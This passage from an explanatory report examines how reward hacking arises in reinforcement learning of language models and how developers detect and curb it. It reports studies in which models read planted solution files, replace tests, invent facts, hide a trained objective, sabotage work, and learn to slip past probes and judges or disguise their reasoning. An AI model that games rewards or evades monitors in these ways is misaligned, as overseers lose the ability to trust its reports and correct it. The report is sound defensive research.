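Outside an experiment, developers have no clean score to compare with the reward, so Wang, Hao and colleagues built a detection agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It receives the steps, prompts, answers, rewards and rubrics, but not the clean score or the bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about a shortcut, counts how often the suspected feature appears at different steps, and narrows down when it became common.

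The best version of the detection agent found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when hacking began differed from the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Its largest error was 82 steps, for the fixed structure, where the change was so gradual that the agent's answer still fell within the reference range. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 steps on average with the same underlying model and by 45 with Claude Sonnet. A simpler monitor that judged sampled checkpoints one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving it the rewards did not help. The detection agent cost about five cents per run.

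All six runs contained hacking, so they can't be used to estimate how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent also read each log after training, when it could compare earlier answers with later ones, so it may be slower to notice a shortcut during training. It sometimes misdescribed what it found, for example by reporting the reassuring tone as padding with comments about the answer.

In one exploratory trial, an agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and placed the onset of a shortcut at step 631 instead of 116. People can make the same error. To date a shortcut properly, an auditor has to find checkpoints where it is rare, checkpoints where it is rising, and later ones where it is common and still earns high rewards.

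### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for a shortcut that nobody had planted. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI investigated further only when the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

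The first clue came from usage data. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the system prompt for "Nerdy" included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explained part of the difference, but mentions also rose from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect that training was also a cause.

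Researchers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task is the right test for a method such as GRPO, but OpenAI did not publish how much the scores differed. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the goblin words may not have raised the scores. Scoring counterfactual pairs, which differ only in whether they mention the creature, would separate the two explanations.

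The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, even though OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt. As mentions of goblins and gremlins rose in those answers, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mentioned creatures, and these mentions became more common in rollouts. Some rollouts were then used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to mention creatures. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further checks found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

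OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which suppresses the words without changing what the model learned.

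OpenAI is the only source for this account, and it reports no training run that left out only the Nerdy reward. Still, the usage data, the comparison of rollouts and the parallel rise all suggest that this reward was the cause. For the housing agency, the risk is that rewarding one kind of letter changes all the others. If the agency rewards a warm tone in bereavement letters, it should also track that tone in eviction letters.

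### Planted loopholes

A model that can open files or run programs has more ways to cheat, and a text search may miss them. Researchers can make cheating easy to verify by planting a loophole and recording whether the model uses it.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested 12 models on 21 text games. The models had access to a simulated file system that contained solutions, bugs in the game's code or, in two-player games, the opponent's instructions. A program flagged each time a model used one of these loopholes. Each attempt was a series of three games, and the models cheated in 17.2% of attempts, averaged over the four kinds of loophole. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, at 8.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, at 28.5%.

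A model's use of one loophole poorly predicted its use of another. Grok read the solution file in 56.3% of attempts but never altered an opponent's instructions. GPT-5.4 never read the solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of attempts. In further tests, most models cheated more on harder games, and explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 realistic computing tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and recorded whether the model opened the files. The table shows the share of runs in which the model opened them, under increasingly specific instructions.

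| Model | No warning | Told not to exploit vulnerabilities | Told of a possible information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

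The general warning is the most realistic case, since a developer who knew the exact loophole would close it. This warning roughly halved the rate for four models but failed with Gemini.

The first column is harder to interpret. The researchers say a notice in the folder told models to stay out, but the printed text only explains what the files are for. A model without other instructions could reasonably treat the files as allowed. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The rates also count only the planted loopholes, so they may have missed other forms of cheating. On another benchmark, which rewards models for passing impossible tests, four of these models cheated in 78% to 100% of tasks.

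Both studies tested finished models, but a developer could run the same tasks on every checkpoint. If the model used loopholes more often at later checkpoints, that would be direct evidence that training is teaching it to do so. If the agency's assistant can open files, the agency could plant one labelled as the grader's answers, containing a distinctive false paragraph number. If a letter repeats that number, the assistant must have used the file. If the assistant can't open files, the agency could ask it about a regulation that doesn't exist, so any description of its contents would be invented. These tests should stay out of the reward, because penalising a model for what a monitor catches has its own risks.

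### A monitoring routine

Before training, the agency should set aside 200 questions and score the starting model's answers to them. It should then save a checkpoint every 20 steps and log these figures:

| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Total reward and each grader's score | One grader accounts for most of the rise |
| Withheld score on the 200 questions | It falls while the reward rises |
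| Share of criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects | It grows |
| Length, refusals, citations and common closing phrases | Any of them changes quickly |
| Use of planted loopholes | It rises above the starting model's rate |

The log also has to include the full text of each rollout, along with its training step, prompt and scores. Without these records, nobody can trace a behaviour back to the reward that favoured it.

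At each checkpoint, someone should read 30 of the highest-scoring rollouts, chosen from different topics. If a shortcut appears in 20% of these high-scoring answers, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing it at least three times, which is usually enough to notice a pattern. If it appears in 5%, the chance of seeing it at least once is 79%. The reader should also see the starting model's answers to the same questions, because a polite closing phrase looks normal in a single letter even if training has added it to every one.

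When the reader suspects a feature, the agency can run three comparisons. It can compare the average reward of answers to the same question with and without the feature, as OpenAI did with the goblins. It can turn a few dozen answers into counterfactual pairs and score both versions. It can also count how often the feature appears at earlier checkpoints, and in letters where the feature should not raise the reward. Every few checkpoints, the lawyer should also compare the current model's answers with the starting model's, without knowing which model wrote which and without using the rubric.

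The rule for stopping should allow for noise. If the change in a question's withheld score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average change over 200 questions has a standard error of 0.2 ÷ √200, or about 0.014. A fall of 0.03 in a single comparison is therefore unlikely to be chance. But the best score among many checkpoints is usually partly luck, so the agency should wait for a second result. A reasonable rule is to pause when the withheld score has been at least 0.03 below its best value at two checks in a row. The agency should also stop if the score has stayed flat for five checks while the reward rises, because further training then adds risk without measurable benefit.

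A dangerous shortcut is reason to pause training immediately, whatever the average score. Suppose the model starts inventing deadlines in 10% of its letters, and each one lowers that letter's withheld score by 0.3. The average would fall by only 0.03, and confirming that drop under the rule would take two checks. Three invented deadlines among the 30 letters would be enough to justify stopping the run.

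## Stopping reward hacking once it is found

Suppose the housing agency pauses training because the assistant has started inventing deadlines. The most direct remedy is to repair the reward, so that an invented deadline no longer earns points, and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. If the agency cannot repair the reward, it can change the training questions to make hacking less attractive. It can also use a separate detector, called a monitor, to flag suspected reward hacking, and then penalise or discard the flagged answers. The least direct methods let the model learn the habit but are meant to keep it out of the finished assistant.

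### Repairing the reward

Sometimes changing a single number is enough to fix reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward combined scores for detail (the number of checkable facts), correctness (the share of those facts that Wikipedia supports) and writing quality. When detail counted double, the model filled its biographies with invented facts.

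| Model | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained with detail counted double | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Trained with equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

A developer who found this fault should correct the weight and go back to a checkpoint from before invented facts became common. Continuing from the faulty model might not work, because with equal weights its invented biographies would still score 1.46 in total, while the more accurate ones in the last row score at most 1.40. Because of this gap, the corrected reward would do little to discourage invented facts. Equal weights also did not close the loophole completely, and the model might still have learned to exploit it in a longer run. A better fix would count only the facts that Wikipedia supports.

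Further training on good examples can also hide a fault instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After they fine-tuned it again on 10,000 examples of harmless chat, the harmful answers almost disappeared in ordinary tests. But when the prompt asked for an answer in a code format like that of the original training data, 0.41% of answers were still harmful. This is only a modest reason to prefer an earlier checkpoint, because the rate is low and the fault came from bad examples rather than a faulty reward.

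Mixing good and bad examples hid much more of the harmful behavior. A model trained on one part insecure code to four parts harmless chat gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests, but 22.3% of the time when the tests used the code format. If the agency has reused answers from the faulty run as training examples, as OpenAI did before it discovered the goblin problem, it should remove those answers too.

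Retraining takes time to find the fault and retest the reward, as well as computing to redo the discarded steps. The computing cost is modest for a small model. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier benchmark by the same three researchers, reports that its more expensive runs cost about $60 each. Retraining a large model costs far more. Some faults have no quick repair, for instance when no available judge can reliably recognise a wrong deadline.

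### Easier training problems

Wong and colleagues tested several other remedies in three environments, each with a loophole that Qwen3-4B learned to exploit without being told to.

| Environment | Reward | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.0 if the program passes its tests, plus 0.5 for valid code | Replacing the tests |
| Medical chat | 1.0 for matching a doctor's answer, or 0.5 for a wrong answer that matches the patient's suggestion | Agreeing with the patient |
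| Biographies | Detail at double weight, plus correctness and quality | Inventing facts |

The experiments used GRPO with groups of 16 answers, and each was repeated ten times with the training data in a different order. A coding run counted as hacked if answers that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if correct answers nearly disappeared.

The researchers compared three sets of coding problems. The starting model solved 20% of the hardest set, 38% of the middle set and 49% of the easiest. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Doubling the length of those runs barely changed the results, so the easier problems made hacking less common as well as delaying it.

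The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 gets full marks by cheating. Its advantage is 1.73 if 3 of the other 15 answers are correct, but only 1.0 if 7 are correct, and those 7 honest answers are reinforced just as strongly.

The agency could apply this by adding questions whose deadline appears in a regulation quoted in the prompt. The model would then often earn full marks honestly, but it would get less practice with hard questions. Easier problems are also not enough by themselves, since six out of ten runs still ended in reward hacking.

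### Why simple penalties failed

For the next remedy, Wong and colleagues penalized coding answers that a monitor flagged as reward hacks. Each flagged answer lost 3.0 points, the full value of a correct program. They used two kinds of monitor. The first was an activation probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether an answer is a hack. They trained the probes on other datasets, such as examples of deception. The second was an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, which received a general description of reward hacking with no mention of the specific loophole.

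Most coding runs still ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge were only slightly better at coding than before training, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

Training had rewarded whatever the monitors missed. In runs with the probe, the model first used hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Once hacking was common, the model's activations also shifted, so the probe missed even more. In runs with the judge, answers that it misclassified as honest became more common. In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A second LLM judge is therefore a less independent check than it seems, although stronger judges might have done better.

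The monitors' accuracy before training did not predict these results well. On a fixed test set, Qwen3 235B was right 85.7% of the time and another monitor, GLM 5.1, was right 85.2% of the time. But models trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor hacked less and solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with Qwen3 235B.

### Why random errors do less harm

To separate the effect of how many errors a monitor makes from the effect of their pattern, the researchers simulated monitors by reversing some correct verdicts at random. At 90% and 70% accuracy, these simulated monitors reduced hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

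The model cannot learn to produce random errors, because nothing in an answer predicts them. Every hack runs the same risk of detection. In the coding environment, an undetected hack earns 3.5 points, so with a 90%-accurate monitor the average is

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for valid code and another 3 if it is correct. When hacking typically took off, the model was solving about 35% of problems. If the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of honest attempts, they earn on average

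0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Trying to solve the problem therefore earns more reward than hacking. Wong and colleagues describe the false alarms as affecting only correct attempts, which would give a figure of about 1.45 and lead to the same conclusion.

If a real monitor with the same accuracy always misses one kind of hack, that kind earns 3.5 every time. Training then makes it more common, as with the invented citations that the agency's judge missed.

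A developer can use a less accurate monitor when the problems are easier for the model. If the monitor's errors are random and equally likely in both directions, the two formulas imply that honest attempts earn a higher average reward than hacking only when the monitor's accuracy exceeds 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems the model solves. The monitor therefore needs an accuracy above 90% if the model solves 20% of the problems, but only above about 76% if it solves 49%.

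### How strongly to penalise

If the penalty is light or infrequent, the model still gains reward by hacking, and in the experiments such penalties did not reduce hacking. A very heavy penalty can teach the model mainly to avoid the monitor. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it rise with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the probe did not flag.

A run can also look successful while its monitor gets worse at detecting hacks. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never hacked, but the share of known hacks the probe detected fell from 89% to 48%. In the agency's case, the letters would show no sign of hacking and the monitor would flag nothing, but it would miss about half of any later hacks.

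Discarding flagged answers is a milder alternative to penalising them. With the probe, it prevented the shift in activations, but the model still exploited the probe's original errors. Even when the researchers used a perfect monitor and discarded every true hack, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. Discarding an answer doesn't teach the model that hacking is wrong, and training still included failed hacks and correct programs that also replaced the tests. Similarly, if the agency discards only letters with invented deadlines, training on letters with invented form names could still reinforce the habit of inventing details.

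### Designs that worked

Wong and colleagues then improved the monitors for the other two environments. They lowered the threshold so the monitors flagged more answers, and replaced the hardest problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge and, when using the probes, discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. Three of the four improved designs brought hacking back to about its level before training.

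| Environment | Monitor | Change in hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Judge | −86.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | −9 points |

The biography probe failed because it recognised only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training.

The successful designs also had drawbacks. At its new threshold, the medical probe caught 75% of hacks in a test set but flagged 48% of the other answers, so training with it would waste many good answers. The model's medical performance nevertheless fell by only 1.2 points. For biographies, the best judge raised correctness to 0.32, while correcting one number in the reward to make the weights equal raised it to 0.49.

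The study covers one small model and loopholes that the researchers already knew about. They also used examples from the same environments to set some of the monitors' thresholds. A developer who is still looking for the loophole would probably get worse results.

### Whether a detector belongs in the reward

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor may find plans to cheat there that don't show in the answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, tests a penalty for such plans. According to Wong and colleagues' summary of the result, the penalty can fail to stop the hacking and lead to reasoning that disguises it.

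*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports a similar effect in three environments. When researchers rewarded a model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning, the monitor became less accurate. In two of the environments, the task reward alone had already sharply reduced the monitor's accuracy, so leaving the monitor out of the reward does not guarantee honest reasoning either.

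The main argument for keeping a detector out of the reward is that its alarms remain informative. Suppose a detector catches 80% of letters with invented deadlines and flags 8 letters in 100. The agency can estimate that about 10 in 100 contain one. If the agency then penalizes the model for letters the detector flags, and the alarms fall to zero, it can't tell from the alarms whether the model has stopped inventing deadlines or is inventing them in ways the detector misses.

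Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced the second outcome in an experiment described in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that allowed three kinds of cheating, with a monitor that recognised only one. After training with a penalty, the model never used the kind the monitor recognised, but it used another in about 26% of its answers. A developer relying on the monitor could have concluded that the model was honest.

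Supporters of penalties can reply that doing nothing is often worse, since every unmonitored run on the standard coding problems ended in hacking. They can also cite the successful designs for medical chat and biographies. *Steering RL Training* reports another success, using a probe trained on examples of the coding loophole itself. Although the probe was only 80% accurate, none of the three runs with a penalty ended in hacking. Those runs lasted 200 steps, half as long as those in the later study. In that study, a probe of the same kind also stopped the hacking, but the model's activations shifted in new runs, so the penalty still weakened the probe.

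The design of the reward matters even when the model's reasoning is visible. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* also tested a reward based on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. This reward kept the monitor's accuracy much higher than a reward for satisfying the monitor did.

Penalties are therefore defensible when the developer cannot repair the reward, provided that some other evidence is kept out of training. The agency should include the housing lawyer's blind reviews in that evidence, because even judges with no part in training can be fooled. It has little reason to penalise the assistant's visible reasoning, since doing so could cost it the best way to see why a letter contains a false deadline.

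### Gradient routing

Ward and colleagues propose a way to use a monitor during training without changing the reward. Their version of gradient routing works in four steps:

1. Freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. Generate answers with both adapters switched on, and score them with the ordinary reward.
3. If the monitor flags an answer, update only the forget adapter, at double strength. Otherwise, update both.
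4. Delete the forget adapter before release.

The developer also trains the model with only the retain adapter switched on, usually on similar tasks without a loophole, so that it works well after the deletion.

The monitor never lowers a score, so the model gains no reward by evading it. Hacks that the monitor misses do update the retain adapter, but there may be few of them, because a model that already gets the full score with a detectable hack gains little from finding another. The forget adapter may also absorb much of what the model learns from missed hacks, though the researchers call their evidence for this weak.

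In the puzzle experiment, the model cheated in up to 38% of answers with both adapters on. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they updated both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of answers. The improvement therefore came from controlling which adapters each answer updated, not just from deleting an adapter.

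A larger test used supervised fine-tuning on records of AI agents doing computing tasks. Half of the records contained hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those hacks. When prompted to cheat, the trained 32-billion-parameter model did so in none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, hacking stayed below about 5% for most methods, so the test showed little difference between them in normal use. The test included only one training run per method.

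Deleting the forget adapter can remove useful skills along with the hacks, and models trained this way often performed worse at the intended task than models trained with a penalty. The method also fails if the model hacks so often that it produces no good answers to learn from, or if what it learns from the flagged hacks has too little in common with the hacks the monitor missed. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors were simple rules, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers chose settings where penalties were known to fail. The agency would rely on an LLM judge, which these experiments did not test, and would need full control of the training code.

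### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a sentence to the training prompt that requests or permits the shortcut, then removes that sentence when deploying the assistant. Ideally, the model learns to cheat when told to, rather than in general. The method takes almost no extra work, but the developer has to know what the unwanted behaviour is.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation prompting with supervised fine-tuning on four kinds of flawed data: programs written only to pass a visible test, restaurant ratings with a misleading pattern, sycophantic answers to mathematics questions, and abusive replies. When the prompts were suitably worded, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four cases and largely preserved the intended skill.

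Telling the model to "behave" as if a user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy much more than telling it to "respond" as if the solution was correct. Sentences that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually protected better against it afterwards, so developers can compare candidate sentences before training. However, the method made two of the six models tested more likely to misbehave on request after training.

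Results with reinforcement learning conflict. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models cheated on arithmetic puzzles almost every time during training, but almost never after the researchers removed the added sentence. Ward and colleagues used the same kind of puzzle and found that inoculation reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In *Steering RL Training*, models from some runs cheated little after training, while models from others learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that best prevented cheating after training also reduced coding performance the most. In Anthropic's test on its own coding tasks, which had a different aim, permission to cheat mainly stopped the cheating from spreading to other misconduct.

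The habit can also return when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a system prompt that asked for them. The model then behaved well on unrelated questions when it had no system prompt. When they restored the training prompt, 21.6% of its answers were harmful or hostile if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The lower figure is more relevant to reinforcement learning, where a model also learns from its own answers. Prompts that were only similar or opposite in meaning to the training prompt had no such effect when GPT-4.1 had written the examples. In other experiments, which used examples from other sources, even an instruction to do the opposite sometimes brought back the unwanted behaviour.

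The agency might add the sentence "any plausible deadline is acceptable for this exercise" during training, but its instructions for the live assistant would probably forbid invented deadlines. Because these conflict, the agency has to test the trained assistant with the live instructions, with the training sentence, and with several variations of each.

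## Auditing the trained model before release

Suppose the housing agency has repaired its reward, retrained the assistant and found nothing alarming in the training log. These steps don't justify releasing it, because the earlier tests covered only answers that somebody thought to score, and training generates many more. If the reward overrates one answer in 1,000, a test of 300 answers has a 74% chance of missing the fault. A training run with 5,000 groups of eight would contain about 40 overrated answers, and GRPO reinforces each one that outscores the rest of its group.

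A habit the model learns from the reward can also spread to letters the reward never scored, just as OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins in responses outside those the reward had scored. The agency has to test the trained model to find either problem.

### Comparing the model before and after training

The agency should give the starting model and the trained model the same questions, with the instructions and settings that the live assistant will use. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that sampling settings, prompt format and software can change a model's scores on reasoning tests. If any of these differ between the two models' tests, the agency can't tell what training changed.

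| Comparison | Questions | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Task | New tenant questions with answers checked by the lawyer | Correct answers |
| Safety | Dangerous requests about gas, fire, threats and eviction | Harmful answers |
| Needless refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Refusals |
| Counterfactual pairs | The same question with another name, pronoun or dialect | Gap in accuracy between the versions |

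A model's total score can rise after training even if it now fails some questions it used to answer correctly. Suppose the starting model answers 300 of 400 questions correctly and the trained model answers 320 correctly. The net gain of 20 could consist of 30 new successes and 10 new failures, or of 90 new successes and 70 new failures.

The second case is also weaker evidence of improvement. The standard error of the net gain is roughly the square root of the number of questions whose result changed, which is 6.3 in the first case and 12.6 in the second. A gain of 20 is therefore 3.2 standard errors in the first case but only 1.6 in the second, so chance could explain the second gain.

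For the counterfactual pairs, the agency should look at the accuracy gap between standard English and dialect as well as the totals. If accuracy rises from 82% to 91% in standard English and from 78% to 80% in dialect, both groups get better answers, but the gap grows from 4 percentage points to 11.

The audit needs questions that were not used in training or monitoring, and a judge that was not used in the reward. The agency used its 200 monitoring questions to decide when to stop training, so the chosen checkpoint's score on them is partly luck. If 30 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 0.01, the highest-scoring one will look about 0.02 better than it is.

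The housing lawyer should repeat her blind comparison with letters from the final model, and mark every serious error as well as the letter she prefers. She could prefer the model's letters in most comparisons even if one in fifty contained a made-up deadline.

### Changes that nobody listed

Fixed tests find only the changes that somebody expected. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, search for others in four steps:

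1. Send the same prompts to both models, and group the prompts by topic.
2. For each topic, have a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and describe how the two models differ.
3. Have another language model judge how well the description fits answers to other prompts, without telling it which model wrote them.
4. Keep the description only if it separates the models better than chance, after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

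To test the method, the researchers prompted a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personalities and compared it with the same model without the prompt. They ran the comparison four times for each personality. In every run, at least one unrelated topic revealed the personality, and on average 65% of them did.

Training can, however, produce subtler changes than a personality set by a prompt. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports a test on a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Two comparison methods correctly reported that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but both missed the assumption about gender. An open-ended comparison therefore can't replace counterfactual pairs.

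*Diff Mining* (2026) presents a method that compares the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning, and lists the tokens that have become more likely. These shifts can reveal a change in the model's behavior even on text unrelated to that change. For example, if training has made the word "immediately" more likely in many contexts, the agency could check whether letters now exaggerate urgency. The agency needs access to both models' probabilities to use this method.

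### Testing outside the intended use

Tenants will ask the assistant about debts, medicines and quarrels with relatives, whatever the agency built it for. The agency should test it on such questions too, starting with tasks similar to those it was trained on.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, provide evidence on how far harmful behavior can spread beyond the setting in which it was trained. They used supervised fine-tuning to make three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sabotage work at Anthropic. For two of these, the examples of sabotage came only from coding sessions, though one was also trained on documents describing the sabotage and its motive. Both also sabotaged their answers to written questions about Anthropic's work. On coding tasks outside the company, sabotage rose in sessions with a format similar to the training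 data, but hardly rose in others.

The training examples showed deliberate sabotage, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often an ordinary reward fault would spread. It does suggest checking similar tasks first. If the assistant once invented deadlines in repair letters, the agency should check benefit letters and summaries of tenants' files before unrelated tasks such as recipes.

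### What a clean result proves

Suppose the lawyer reads 300 independent conversations and finds no invented deadline. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 conversations the bound is about 1%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

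| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. If the agency finds one failure in n conversations, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so it would need roughly 475 conversations to bring the bound down to 1%. It must not discard the failed conversation and start again until a batch has no failures.

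The formula also assumes that whoever checks the conversations recognises every failure. If a judge catches only half of them, 3,000 conversations with no detected failures give a bound of about 0.2%, not 0.1%. Repeating the same questions doesn't help much if a fault depends on the question, because 3,000 answers to 50 questions are then closer to 50 trials than to 3,000. The bound for 50 trials is about 6%.

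Reading 3,000 letters at three minutes each would take the lawyer 150 hours. The agency can use code to compare every deadline with the one stored for that question, and have the lawyer read a smaller sample for errors that code can't detect.

### Why test prompts must resemble real use

Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations about heating and never on other topics. If a general test set of 300 questions includes 15 about heating, there is a 74% chance that the test finds no dangerous advice. In January, when heating makes up 40% of tenants' questions, the assistant would give dangerous advice in 0.8% of all conversations, or 8,000 in a million.

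The agency can prevent this by testing each important topic separately and weighting each result by its topic's share of real questions. For heating alone, it would need about 300 clean conversations to lower the bound to 1%. The questions should come from a full year of real correspondence, with names removed but spelling mistakes, missing facts and anger left in.

Treutlein and colleagues found that some of their saboteurs would be hard to tell from harmless models without material from Anthropic's own work. One saboteur's private reasoning also included the question of whether a request was "real or a test". A model that detects a test may behave better in it than in use, which is another reason to copy real letters closely.

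An automated auditor's prompts depend on what people give it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing agent, can change with the material it receives, such as an existing codebase or transcripts of the tested model. The agency should therefore give the auditor the same material for the audits before and after training, and keep that material with the results.

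### Anthropic's hidden-objective audit

Researchers can test how much an audit can find by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know about it to investigate. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model first trained on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for needless decimal places or film recommendations. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught it to act on these biases and hide its objective. Four teams investigated the model blind. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

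The audit is difficult because the habits look unrelated. An auditor may notice a film recommendation at the end of a science answer, but must connect it with dozens of other oddities to find the objective. The housing agency would have an easier task because it knows its own reward. For each feature that its graders might overrate, it can measure whether the trained model uses that feature more than the starting model did.

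Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended largely on tools for inspecting the model's internal workings and searching its training data. The researchers had used this problem to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

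### The replication on Llama

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model with Llama 3.3 70B and released it. They used the same synthetic documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They left five biases out of these pairs, but the model learned to exploit those as well. The documents had described these five biases, so the model was applying information from its training rather than discovering new flaws.

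Further training then taught the model not to confess, and automated questioning almost never revealed its objective afterwards. Asking the model to write the user's next message also failed, as did asking it to complete a text about "the assistant". In the original audit, these indirect methods had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

An internal feature of the Llama model became active where the model exploited a bias, and also when it processed the documents about the biases. This is promising, but no team of auditors tested whether the feature would help them find the objective. The more practical lesson for the housing agency is that a model's denial is weak evidence. The agency can compare the model's letters with those of the starting model without relying on what the model says about itself.

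### Newer tests of auditors

*AuditBench* covers more kinds of fault. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, deference to users who are wrong, and invented citations. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behavior.

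| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
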